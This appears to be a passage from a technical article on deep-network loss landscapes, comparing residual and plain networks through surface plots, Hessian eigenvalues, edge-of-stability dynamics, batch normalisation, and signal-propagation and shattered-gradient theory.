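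*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Winning Lottery Tickets* (2021) redrew the slice of the loss surface for the 56-layer plain network, using the weights that Li and colleagues had released but images from the test set. Because the weights were the same, this checked the plotting but not the training. The surface already looked chaotic when the loss came from a single image. For a network with skip connections, the plot had taken shape by ten images and barely changed between 1,000 and 3,000. If each image had its own unrelated bumps, they would largely cancel in an average over the 50,000 images that Li and colleagues used. Many images must therefore share much of the roughness, which suggests that it comes from changes in the network's whole behaviour as the weights move.

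The effect of depth on a residual network's loss surface depends on which part of the surface one examines. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) moved one block of layers at a time in a straight line from its random starting weights to its trained weights, keeping the rest of the network fixed in its trained state. On some of these lines the loss rose before it fell. These barriers were higher in deeper residual networks, yet the deeper networks had better test accuracy. Depth therefore changed the surface even with skip connections, in places that a random slice around the minimiser does not reach.

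### More filters per layer

Li and colleagues first studied width by comparing the narrow residual networks with the 18-, 34- and 50-layer ones in the table, which have 64 filters in their first layers instead of 16. Both the wide and the narrow networks had smooth slices, so the comparison could not show that width prevents chaos. In the published paper, they replaced it with a better experiment, keeping the depth at 56 layers and multiplying the number of filters in every layer by 2, 4 or 8, both with and without skip connections. Each convolutional filter spans all the channels of the layer before it, so multiplying the filters by 8 multiplies the weights by about 64, from 856,000 to roughly 55 million.

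| Filters per layer | Test error with skip connections (%) | Test error without (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 5.89 | 13.31 | 7.42 |
| × 2 | 5.07 | 10.26 | 5.19 |
| × 4 | 4.34 | 9.69 | 5.35 |
| × 8 | 3.93 | 8.70 | 4.77 |

As the plain networks widened, their slices became less chaotic, with broad regions that looked convex. At every width, the networks with skip connections had wider contours around the minimiser. Any explanation of the roughness has to account for width, because 56 plain layers produce a rough surface only when they are also narrow.

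Width did not make the plain networks as good as the residual ones. Even with eight times the filters, the 56-layer plain network had a higher test error than the narrow 20-layer plain network, which got 8.18%. Smoother surfaces also cannot explain all of the improvement from width. From the narrowest to the widest network, test error fell by 35% without skip connections and by 33% with them, although the residual networks had no chaotic surface to smooth out. The simplest explanation is that extra filters help both kinds of network for the same reason, such as greater capacity, and also change the pictured surface in plain networks. The plots give only test errors, so they do not show how much of the gain came from fitting the training images better.

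### A basin around the minimiser

Li and colleagues noticed that every slice seemed to consist of a central region of low loss with convex contours and a surrounding region of high loss with non-convex contours. They developed an explanation from this of why some networks are easy to train.

A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of one tenth has a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. With standard random initialisation, networks start at a loss below about 2.5. In the residual networks and the shallow plain network, the convex region around the minimiser extends up to a loss of 4 or more. Because a random start has a lower loss than the edge of this region, Li and colleagues thought that it would probably lie inside. SGD could then reach the minimiser without entering the irregular region outside.

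In the 56- and 110-layer plain networks, the convex region ends at a lower loss. If it ends below 2.3, a network that starts at that loss begins in the chaotic region. Li and colleagues argued that gradients there carry no useful information. The published version of their paper connects this with shattered gradients, which are almost unrelated from one input to the next. The hypothesis would also explain why the starting weights matter so much for deep networks, since better ones might put the start inside the convex region.

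As further support, Li and colleagues reported that SGD could not train a plain network with 156 layers, even at very low learning rates. The low rates make it unlikely that the steps were too large for a steep surface, but the failure is consistent with almost any explanation of why plain networks get worse with depth. With no trained weights to draw a slice around, they also could not check whether the basin had become even shallower.

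### Where a random start lies

A point's loss does not determine which basin it is in. The two-weight network from the first section has a loss of 0.5625 at both (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), but gradient descent leads from the first point to the minimum at (1, 1) and from the second to the minimum at (−1, −1). Likewise, a random start with a loss of 2.3 could be lower than the rim of the pictured basin but far from that basin.

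Marking the starting point of training on the plot would not show how far it is from the minimiser, because nearly all of that distance lies outside a random plane. The mark would sit almost exactly on the minimiser, where the 56-layer residual network has a loss of 0.004, although its true loss at the start is about 2.3.

Vlaar and Frankle measured the loss along the straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights. Their main network was an 18-layer residual network with batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10. The test loss stayed at the level of guessing until shortly before the end of the line, then fell. Two earlier groups had seen the same pattern in other modern networks.

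This is hard to reconcile with a start inside a convex basin. If the surface were convex between the two points, the loss halfway along could be no higher than the average of the losses at the ends, which is a little over 1.15 here, but it was still near 2.3. Vlaar and Frankle plotted the loss on test images, but a network that performs at chance on those images halfway along the line has presumably not fitted the training images there either. The result agrees with Li and colleagues' division of the surface into a low basin and a high surrounding region, but it puts the start of an easily trained residual network in the surrounding region, where their hypothesis places only the deep plain networks. Training can evidently succeed from outside the convex region around the eventual minimiser, as long as there is a usable downhill route, which need not be straight.

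Vlaar and Frankle also tested a start with higher loss. When they trained the same network without weight decay, the loss on the straight line rose above its starting value in some runs. They then trained from the weights at the top of such a barrier. Although the comparison of heights would suggest that this start was riskier, training went faster than from the original random start and ended with higher test accuracy, on average over five runs. The test is not entirely fair, because the top of the barrier lies on the way to a known good solution and so already contains some of its weights. It does show that a lower starting loss is not always better.

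They also changed the data, the optimiser and the network, and concluded more broadly that the shape of the line is no reliable guide to final test accuracy. Removing batch normalisation left the line without barriers, but the network did worse. A fixed learning rate of 0.01 gave a plateau and better accuracy, while other fixed rates removed the plateau and lowered accuracy. However, they measured successful optimisation by test accuracy, so their comparison does not separate networks that failed to fit the training images from those that fitted them but generalised badly.

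The deep plain networks also made more progress in training than SGD should make from a region with uninformative gradients. The 110-layer network ended with a training loss of 0.258 and classified 91% of its training images correctly. The 56-layer network ended at 0.192 or 0.024, depending on the initial learning rate. Both 56-layer runs had the same architecture and the same kind of random start, so where they started relative to a basin cannot explain the eightfold difference. Narrow, ill-conditioned valleys explain it more naturally, since large steps bounce between their walls and small steps can follow them down.

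Each slice is centred on the point where training ended, so it can't show whether a rough surface made training go badly or training went badly first and left SGD in a rough region. Drawing slices around the random starting points at each depth would test the hypothesis more directly.

Some version of the idea may still be right, because the starting point can decide the outcome. The gated networks that He and colleagues trained reached very different test errors on the same surface when their gates started at different settings. But the pictures do not show that a basin's rim is the reason.

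### A sudden or a gradual change

In the earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues wrote that the surface "suddenly" changes from nearly convex to chaotic as networks get deeper. The published summary of contributions uses "quickly" instead, though both versions describe the change as spontaneous. These words suggest a threshold, but Li and colleagues plotted plain networks of only three depths, of which one looked smooth and two looked rough. The change could be a jump somewhere between 20 and 56 layers, or a steady increase in roughness over the whole range.

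Roughness that grows steadily with depth can look like a sudden jump on a plot. If roughness grew by 10% with each layer, it would be 6.7 times its original size after 20 layers, 208 times after 56 and about 36,000 times after 110. The growth rate is the same at every depth, but on a plot with a fixed scale the roughness might be invisible at 20 layers and obvious at 56. Real networks need not follow this rule. He and colleagues trained plain networks with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers and found that training error rose with each increase in depth. This fits a gradual decline in trainability, but they did not plot the loss surfaces.

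If the change is gradual, some roughness should already exist at 20 layers, where Li and colleagues could barely see a difference. Two later studies looked for it with topological data analysis, which replaces visual judgement with counts and averages. The method works like flooding a landscape. As the water rises, a pool appears at each local minimum, and two pools join when the water reaches the lowest pass between them. This pass is a saddle point, and a merge tree is a diagram of which pools join at which level. A pool's persistence is the height from its lowest point to the pass where it joins a deeper pool.

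For example, suppose seven neighbouring points have losses of 5, 1, 4, 2, 3, 0 and 6. Pools form at 0, 1 and 2. At level 3, the pool that began at 2 joins the one that began at 0, so its persistence is 3 − 2 = 1. At level 4, the pool that began at 1 joins them, so its persistence is 4 − 1 = 3. A smooth bowl would have one pool and no passes.

Xie, Geniesse and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective*, used merge trees to compare 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10, four with skip connections and four without. Average accuracy was 92% with the connections and 90% without. In the example they show, the slice of the residual network had a single minimum and no saddle points, while the merge tree of the plain network had many branches. This structure became visible in the plain network's plot only after Xie and colleagues cut off the extreme loss values that had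 stretched the height scale.

Among the eight networks, those without skip connections had more saddle points but a lower average persistence. Adding small dips to a surface can make it less smooth while lowering the average. Software often counts the deepest pool as lasting until the water covers the highest point, which gives this pool a persistence of 6 in the example above and makes the average for all three pools 3.3. A bowl of the same height with only the deepest pool would have an average of 6. So the plain 20-layer surfaces probably contain many shallow dips and few high barriers. These dips might hinder training only slightly, since the networks still reached 90% accuracy.

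In *Landscaper*, an overlapping group, Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026), combined such measurements into one number for 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10. For each pool, they divided the persistence by the range of losses in the plot and multiplied by the pool's share of the grid points, then averaged over the pools. A higher value means a rougher surface, with deeper or more widely separated basins. The average was 0.00015 with skip connections and 0.0057 without them, almost 40 times as high.

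This factor is uncertain because the spread across random seeds in the plain networks was 0.0098, larger than the average. The measure cannot be negative, so a few very rough runs probably account for much of the average, and typical plain and residual networks may differ by less. The measure also depends on training conditions. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, with a different kind of convolutional network, the measure was 0.130 after ordinary training and 0.294 after a network had memorised 1,000 images without regularisation.

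The topological studies also plotted different slices from those of Li and colleagues. Chen and colleagues used the directions in which the trained network's loss curves most, while Xie and colleagues used both these and random directions. Directions of high curvature are more likely to reveal structure that random ones average away. Both papers nevertheless found a difference at a depth where the original pictures suggested almost none. This favours a gradual change, or at least means that skip connections don't begin to matter at the same depth as any threshold for visible chaos. Neither paper measured plain networks of 32 or 44 layers, where a sudden change would have to appear.

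In shallow networks, extra depth may even improve the surface. Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues (2019), in *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology*, studied small fully connected networks with up to three hidden layers. They sampled points throughout a box in weight space, rather than around trained weights, and recorded the loss at each local minimum and at the lowest pass leading from it to a deeper one. The difference between the two is the least an optimiser must climb to reach a deeper minimum. As the networks gained layers, both the minima and the passes moved to lower losses. This sampling works only for very small networks, since Barannikov and colleagues tested their algorithm in at most 15 dimensions, and the smallest residual network above has about 270,000.

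## Curvature measured with and without skip connections

Li and colleagues' pictures suggest that removing skip connections makes minimisers sharper. If so, the eigenvalues of the Hessian at those points should be larger. Two research groups tested this in 2019 and got opposite results.

### Estimating eigenvalues without the Hessian

Like Böttcher and Wheeler, both groups worked only with products Hv of the Hessian H and a vector v, without computing the full Hessian. Each product takes about as much computation as one more gradient. Repeated products find the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, but finding the trace and the full distribution of the eigenvalues takes further steps.

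Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of H, the sum of all its eigenvalues. It draws random vectors v with entries of +1 or −1 and averages vᵀHv. Products of two different entries of v average zero and every squared entry is 1, so the average approaches the sum of H's diagonal entries, which is the trace. At the minimum (1, 1) of the two-weight network, all four entries of H are 2. The vector (1, 1) gives 8 and (1, −1) gives 0, which average to 4, the trace. As in a random slice, negative eigenvalues can cancel positive ones in the trace.

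Stochastic Lanczos quadrature avoids this cancellation by estimating how all the eigenvalues are distributed. It starts with a random vector, computes m products with H, and condenses the results into a small m × m matrix T. The eigenvalues of T serve as sample positions for the eigenvalues of H, and the squared first entry of each eigenvector of T gives the share of H's eigenvalues near the corresponding position. The method then replaces each position with a narrow bell curve, adds up the curves, and averages over several starting vectors.

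In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) used 90 products per starting vector. They checked the method on a network with 15,910 weights, whose eigenvalues they could also compute exactly. The area between the estimated and exact curves was 0.0012, where each curve encloses an area of 1, so numerical error probably doesn't explain the conflicting results.

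### Opposite results for the same change

Ghorbani and colleagues trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with and without its skip connections. After 40,000 steps, or about 102 passes through the data, the Hessian eigenvalues were all much closer to zero in the network without skip connections. By this measure, removing the connections made the surface flatter, and Ghorbani and colleagues noted that this contradicted Li and colleagues' pictures. The comparison covers one depth and one point in training.

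Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, made the same change at 20, 32, 38 and 56 layers and followed the curvature throughout training. Removing the skip connections slightly raised the trace, the largest eigenvalue and the range of the eigenvalues at every depth. The results on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, agreed for the depths they tested there, 20 to 38 layers. They also removed batch normalisation from the same networks. The table gives the accuracy of each version on CIFAR-10:

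| Network | 20 layers | 32 layers | 38 layers | 56 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | 92.01% | 92.05% | 92.37% | 93.59% |
| Without skip connections | 90.66% | 89.8% | 88.92% | 87.38% |
| Without batch normalisation | 87.27% | 66.57% | 53.65% | Did not train |

Removing skip connections lowers accuracy by 1.4 points at 20 layers and by 2.3, 3.5 and 6.2 points at the greater depths. The drop grows without a sudden jump between 20 and 56 layers, the range that Li and colleagues' plots left unresolved. Yao and colleagues also removed the skip connections from only one of the network's three stages at a time. At 56 layers, this lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.3 points, so the drop seems to depend on how many consecutive layers lack skip connections.

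### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Ghorbani and colleagues tested 32 layers, which lies between the smooth case at 20 and the rough one at 56, so depth might explain why their result differs from the pictures. But Yao and colleagues also tested 32 layers and found the opposite change, so depth can't explain why the two studies disagree.

The scale of the weights could explain more. In a layer with batch normalisation, making a filter 20% longer leaves the network's output unchanged but lowers the curvature along that filter's weights by about 31%. If the plain network had longer filters, all its eigenvalues would shrink together, which is the pattern Ghorbani and colleagues saw. Both groups compared raw eigenvalues, whereas Li and colleagues' filter-normalised slices correct for filter length.

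Ghorbani and colleagues compared the networks at step 40,000, exactly when their schedule cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01. In a separate measurement, they found that the large eigenvalues of ResNet-32 shrank considerably after this cut, so comparing the networks a few thousand steps earlier or later could give a different result.

The Hessian describes the surface only very close to a point, while the standard slices reach much further. A surface can be flat around the minimiser and rough further out, so small eigenvalues at the minimiser are consistent with a rough slice. Li and colleagues' eigenvalue-ratio maps, which extend away from the minimiser, showed large negative curvature in the rough regions. However, small eigenvalues at the minimiser do conflict with their remark that the deep plain networks ended in fairly sharp minima.

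Yao and colleagues' evidence is broader, covering four depths and two datasets, and their three measures agree. It suggests that removing skip connections slightly raises the curvature near the minimiser. The pictures of the 56-layer networks with and without skip connections differ greatly, so most of that difference probably lies further from the minimiser.

### The learning rate also affects sharpness

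Even the slight increase may not come from the architecture alone, because the learning rate affects where training ends. On the elongated bowl from the previous section, whose largest curvature is 25, gradient descent diverged at learning rates above 0.08, or 2/25. In general, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges on such a surface if the largest curvature exceeds 2/η. The weights then jump back and forth across the minimum in growing steps.

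The two-weight network shows what can happen on a surface that is not a parabola. Near its minimum at (2.5, 0.4), the largest curvature is 12.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, and gradient descent starting from (2.5, 0.41) settles almost where it began. With a learning rate of 0.2, the limit is only 10, so from the same point the weights overshoot by more and more for about ten steps. Each overshoot also brings the two weights closer in size, which moves them towards flatter minima. They settle near (1.71, 0.58), where the largest curvature is 6.6, almost half that at the minimum reached with the smaller learning rate.

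Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found a similar effect in real networks. They used the whole training set for every step and tracked the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian). It rose during training until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise towards the new, higher limit.

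Avoiding this regime would make training very slow. In an 11-layer VGG network with batch normalisation, the sharpness would have risen from 6.4 to 2,227.6 with infinitely small steps. Training with a learning rate that stayed below the limit throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a learning rate of 0.16.

This matters for the pictures because Li and colleagues started the residual networks at 0.1 and some of the deep plain ones at 0.01. They used Nesterov momentum, for which Cohen and colleagues derive the limit

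(2 + 2β) / (η(1 + 2β)),

where β sets how much of the previous step carries over. With the common choice β = 0.9, the limit is about 14 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 136 at 0.01. The smaller rate therefore tolerates ten times the curvature, and the deep plain networks could have ended in sharper places for this reason alone. Yao and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness. They trained each network with five starting rates between 0.1 and 0.001 and analysed the most accurate result, so a plain network and its residual counterpart may have had different rates.

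These limits do not predict the eigenvalues of either group's networks, because both groups trained with small batches. Cohen and colleagues found that smaller batches lead to lower sharpness, which need not settle at any fixed value. Sharpness also falls late in training with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. For two classes, the second derivative of this loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, so it shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Greater confidence after the learning rate was cut may partly explain why Ghorbani and colleagues saw the eigenvalues shrink even though the cut had raised the limit.

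The 56-layer plain network apparently had a rough slice of the loss surface with either starting learning rate, so the learning rate explains sharp minimisers better than it explains the rough surface around them.

*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) addresses why gradient descent makes progress at the edge of stability, which is still an active question. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function on which the final sharpness is just below 2/η, and proved why. In other simple models the final sharpness is often well below this limit, as in the two-weight example, where it is 6.6 and the limit is 10.

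### Sharpness and depth without skip connections

Cohen and colleagues also measured the effect of depth by training fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. To remove the learning rate from the comparison, they used a numerical method that approximates infinitely small steps. The sharpness rose more in the deeper networks. In another set of networks, with two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units each, it rose more in the narrower ones. Depth and width have the same effects in Li and colleagues' pictures, although Cohen and colleagues' networks are far shallower and have no skip connections.

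A chain of single weights illustrates one reason for the effect of depth. With an input and a correct output of 1, as before, a network whose output is w₁w₂…w_L x has the loss (1 − w₁w₂…w_L)². When every weight is 1, the loss is zero and every entry of the Hessian is 2. The curvature along each separate weight is therefore 2 at any depth, but the largest eigenvalue is 2L, because moving all the weights together changes the output L times as fast as moving one. Skip connections do not reduce the curvature here, because they only shift the surface, as in the two-weight example.

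*Depth, Not Data* (2026) finds the same linear growth in networks with many units per layer but no ReLUs. The Hessian's eigenvalues split into a group of large eigenvalues and a group of small ones. Between two and seven layers, the average of the large eigenvalues grew in proportion to depth, while that of the small ones hardly changed. The split also appeared in networks with tanh, a smooth nonlinear function, after each layer.

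The chain's largest eigenvalue is high because the Hessian links every layer to every other. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) measures such links in fully connected networks with 8, 10 and 12 layers. The links weakened roughly exponentially with the distance between two layers in plain networks, and more slowly in residual networks. If the layers' own curvatures were equal, the stronger long-range links could give a residual network the larger top eigenvalue that Ghorbani and colleagues found. But the two kinds of network also differed in their normalisation, so the slower weakening may not be due to the skip connections.

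### Sharpness at the start of training

Curvature in the first steps can make training diverge at once, so it is a better candidate for explaining why a network failed to train than curvature at the minimiser, which training reaches only at the end. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, measured the largest eigenvalue at the start and during training in image classifiers and language models. Training succeeded only when the weights reached a region where this eigenvalue was at most about 2/η. Runs that diverged were outside this region shortly before they failed.

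One of their networks, a wide 28-layer residual network without batch normalisation, diverged within three steps at a learning rate of 0.1. It trained at that rate when the learning rate was first raised gradually from zero, a procedure called warm-up. During the warm-up, the largest eigenvalue fell and stayed close to the limit, which shrinks as the learning rate rises, as if the growing steps were pushing the weights into flatter regions. The network could also train at 0.1 from starting weights chosen for low curvature. But when the usual starting weights were multiplied by 1.5, it diverged at rates above 0.01.

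Initial curvature does not reliably predict whether training will diverge. Some runs began well below the limit and diverged because the curvature rose sharply in the first steps, while others began above it and recovered. Gilmer and colleagues also found that ResNet-50 started in a sharper region when the normalisation and ReLU came at the front of each block. It then diverged at learning rates above 0.5, whereas with the original block it could train at rates as high as 10. Yet He and colleagues trained their 1,001-layer network much better with the front placement, so lower initial curvature does not by itself identify the better design for very deep networks.

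High early curvature would explain why some deep plain networks needed a smaller learning rate, even if the loss surface were not chaotic. Gilmer and colleagues did not remove skip connections, so their experiments don't show whether plain networks start in sharper regions. High early curvature also would not explain why Li and colleagues could not train the 156-layer plain network even with very low learning rates, which should prevent instability from high curvature.

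### Batch normalisation and smoothness

Batch normalisation, which Li and colleagues kept in their plain networks, is also said to smooth the loss surface. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar and colleagues argued that this is how it speeds up training. They proved that, under certain conditions, batch normalisation lowers the bounds on how fast the loss and its gradient can change with the weights of one layer. As Ghorbani and colleagues objected, bounds for single layers do not limit the curvature of the whole network, and the chain of weights is an example.

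Yao and colleagues tested the claim on whole networks and found that it depends on depth. Removing batch normalisation from ResNet-20 lowered the trace, and the largest eigenvalue at the end of training was about 100 instead of 150. In ResNet-32 the trace rose to about 10,000, compared with 2,000 for the standard network, and ResNet-38 also became sharper. ResNet-56 did not train at all without batch normalisation at any of the learning rates they tried.

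Without batch normalisation, ResNet-20's loss surface became flatter but its accuracy fell by almost five points, so a flatter surface is not always easier to train on. Early in training, its eigenvalues clustered around zero, which leaves gradient descent with many nearly flat directions. Qi makes a related theoretical argument about skip connections. In a deep plain network, the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the network's first derivatives shrink towards zero with depth, so a small gradient no longer guarantees a low loss. If something similar happened in Ghorbani and colleagues' plain ResNet-32, its small eigenvalues could be a symptom of poor training.

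Santurkar and colleagues also measured effective smoothness, which compares the change in the gradient along an update with the distance moved. A lower value means a smoother surface. For a deep network without ReLUs, the value was much lower with batch normalisation. Cohen and colleagues showed that this result came from measuring across a distance 30 times as long as an actual training step. Over one actual step, the value stayed at about 2/η with and without batch normalisation. They suggest that the difference at longer distances may explain why the normalised network can use larger steps.

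Batch normalisation can make the surface sharper at the start of training. *Is Batch Norm unique?* (Rao and Sohl-Dickstein, 2020) compared normalisation methods in a 26-layer network without skip connections. Batch normalisation gave the widest range of eigenvalues before training, in line with the theory that it makes gradients explode in untrained plain networks. The largest eigenvalue then fell quickly, and no large negative eigenvalues remained after 50 steps. Gilmer and colleagues likewise found that DenseNets with batch normalisation started in sharper regions than those without it.

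Ghorbani and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation helps by removing outliers, a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest. As in the elongated bowl, the steepest directions limit the learning rate, which slows progress along the flatter ones. In ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, almost all of the gradient lay along the ten sharpest directions, and it was nearly perpendicular to the direction towards the final weights. Outliers can make gradients uninformative even on a convex surface, not only in the chaotic regions to which Li and colleagues attributed the problem.

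### How close to convex the surfaces are

The loss surfaces of residual networks are nearly convex only by some measures. Ghorbani and colleagues found that large negative eigenvalues of the Hessian dominated when ResNet-32 was randomly initialized, but disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1% of training. After that, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero.

ResNet-18, which has skip connections, gave a different result on ImageNet, where it reached 71.9% validation accuracy. At the end of training, its downward and upward curvature were almost equal. The negative eigenvalues had a total size of 0.434 on Ghorbani and colleagues' scale, and the positive ones 0.449. The sums of squares, which give more weight to large eigenvalues, were 0.025 for the negative ones and 0.036 for the positive ones. On CIFAR-10, the sums of squares were 0.025 and 0.179, so the surface there was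 much closer to convex.

Li and colleagues' ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue can miss negative curvature of this kind. If a Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred of −1, the ratio is only 1%, but the total downward curvature equals the total upward curvature. Random slices can miss it too. If the roughly 11 million eigenvalues of ResNet-18 all had the same magnitude, a 3% surplus of upward curvature would be enough to hide the saddle. In a real network, a small share of the eigenvalues accounts for much of the curvature, so some slices might reveal the saddle.

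Ghorbani and colleagues suspected that the size of the dataset made the difference, because networks can fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly but not ImageNet. A standard decomposition of the Hessian, which Cohen and colleagues use for another purpose, supports this. For one image with class scores z₁, z₂, … and loss ℓ,

H = Jᵀ(∇²ℓ)J + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ) ∇²zⱼ,

where J contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, ∇²ℓ is taken with respect to the scores and ∇²zⱼ with respect to the weights. With cross-entropy, the first term never curves downward, so all negative curvature comes from the second. The factors ∂ℓ/∂zⱼ in that term are the differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones, and they vanish when the network fits the image's label exactly.

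A network that fits its training images badly can therefore have more negative curvature. Li and colleagues' 56-layer plain network ended with a much higher training loss than its residual counterpart, so some of the negative curvature around the plain network's minimiser may be a result of its poor fit to the data rather than the cause.

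## How depth affects gradients in untrained networks

Studying untrained networks makes it easier to tell the causes of poor training from its results. Their weights are random, so a difference between a shallow and a deep network, or between a plain and a residual one, must come from the architecture. If the layers are also very wide, the random contributions to each unit average out, and researchers can calculate how signals and gradients change from layer to layer.

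### Signals in a wide random network

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, analysed fully connected networks in which each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function φ. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the previous layer, and the biases have variance σ_b². In a wide layer, the weighted sums are spread across the units like a Gaussian with mean zero, so their mean square q describes them completely. From one layer to the next it changes by

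qˡ = σ_w² E[φ(√qˡ⁻¹ z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard normal number and E is the average over it. When φ is tanh, q usually settles at a fixed value q* within about four layers.

For two different inputs, what matters is the correlation c between their weighted sums, which is 1 if the sums are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Each layer turns the old correlation into a new one. Identical inputs stay identical, so a correlation of 1 never changes. The fate of two slightly different inputs depends on

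χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²],

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Each layer multiplies the squared size of a small difference by χ, on average. If χ is below 1, differences shrink and all inputs eventually look the same to the network, which is the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, nearby inputs move apart, which is the chaotic phase. The boundary, χ = 1, is known as the edge of chaos. Larger weights push a tanh network towards the chaotic phase, and larger biases push it towards the ordered one. When Poole and colleagues passed a circle of inputs through random networks, small weights contracted it and large weights tangled it within ten layers.

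Poole and colleagues use "chaos" as physicists do, to mean that small differences grow exponentially. They hold the weights fixed and vary the input. Li and colleagues instead use "chaotic" to describe how irregular a plot of the loss looks when the weights vary and the training set stays fixed. Their plots also show the loss around trained weights, while Poole and colleagues' theory is about random ones.

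### The depth beyond which training fails

In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) used this theory to predict which networks can be trained. In both phases, the correlation between two inputs approaches a limit c* that does not depend on the inputs. After l layers, its distance from c* is proportional to e^(−l/ξ), where ξ is called the depth scale. At a depth of several times ξ, every pair of inputs has nearly the same correlation, so the last layers have almost no information about which inputs were similar. In the ordered phase, ξ = −1/ln χ, which is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9, about 100 for χ = 0.99, and grows without limit as χ approaches 1, the edge of chaos.

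Gradients pass backward through the same layers, and each layer also multiplies their squared size by χ, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed this in random networks with 240 layers.

They then trained fully connected tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ on both datasets and with both optimisers tested. For χ = 0.9, that would be about 57 layers. The successful networks fitted all their training images but reached only 55% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the depth scale predicts whether a network can be trained, not how well it generalises.

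An experiment with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, shows that stable gradient sizes are not enough to make a deep network trainable. The weights can still keep gradient sizes steady, but two copies of the same input no longer stay identical, because different units are missing each time. The depth scale for correlations, ξ, is then finite everywhere. Switching off only 1% of the units limited training to about 100 layers, and ξ again predicted which networks would train. *Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) calculates the level at which correlations settle under dropout, and finds that smooth activation functions and kinked ones such as ReLU follow different scaling laws.

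*Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) varied how strongly tanh units saturate along the edge of chaos, and concluded that starting on this edge is necessary but not sufficient for the best training.

Schoenholz and colleagues' analysis does not cover ReLU, whose outputs can grow without limit. According to *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019), the edge of chaos for ReLU is a single point, with no biases and σ_w² = 2. This is also the usual choice of starting weights for ReLU networks. It keeps both q and the size of the gradients constant, and the correlation changes by

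c → (√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) c) / π.

Repeating this step raises the correlation between two unrelated inputs to 0.95 after 20 layers, 0.99 after 56 and 0.997 after 110. The remaining difference, 1 − c, shrinks more slowly than exponentially. For large l, the formula implies that it is approximately 9π²/(2l²) after l layers. Batch normalisation changes this behaviour completely.

### From brown noise to white noise

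Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, asked why residual networks train better than plain ones even when initialisation and batch normalisation have dealt with vanishing and exploding gradients. They suspected that the answer lay in how the gradients at different inputs relate to each other. To study this in isolation, they built random ReLU networks that take a single number x and output a single number, with 200 units in each hidden layer. They then computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced values of x between −2 and 2.

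With one hidden layer, the slope at x is the sum of the output weights of all units whose ReLUs are active (give a positive output) there. As x increases, units switch on one after another, and each adds a random number to the sum. The slope therefore follows a random walk, also called brown noise, and neighbouring inputs have similar slopes because they share most of their active units. In a plain 24-layer network, the slopes looked like white noise, so the slope at one point did not help predict the slope at the next. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients shattered. In a 50-layer residual network, the slopes were between brown and white noise.

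Training uses slopes with respect to weights, not inputs. But by the chain rule, the slope for a weight has as a factor the slope of the output with respect to the unit the weight feeds, and that unit is an input to all later layers.

To calculate how fast gradients shatter, Balduzzi and colleagues assume that any two images are "typical datapoints". Each image activates half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both, as if each image activated units at random and independently of the other. The slope of the output with respect to a unit is a sum over paths from that unit to the output, with one unit per layer. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if all its units are active. Because the weights are independent with mean zero, the products for different paths are uncorrelated. The correlation between the slopes for two images is therefore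 the fraction of one image's active paths that are also active for the other.

Suppose there are three layers of four units. Each image activates two units per layer, which gives 2³ = 8 active paths. The images share one active unit per layer and therefore one path, so the correlation is 1/8. In general, each layer halves it, and L layers give

correlation = 1/2^L.

A skip connection gives every path the option of bypassing a layer, whichever units are active. Without batch normalisation, each layer then contributes 1 + 1 to the variance of the slope and 1 + ½ to the covariance between two images, so the correlation falls to (3/4)^L. The variance also doubles with every layer. Batch normalisation inside the residual branches makes it grow in proportion to depth instead. If a factor β also scales down the branches, the variance is 1 + β²(L − 1) and the covariance is

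∏ₗ (1 + ½β² / (1 + β²(l − 1))), for l from 1 to L − 1.

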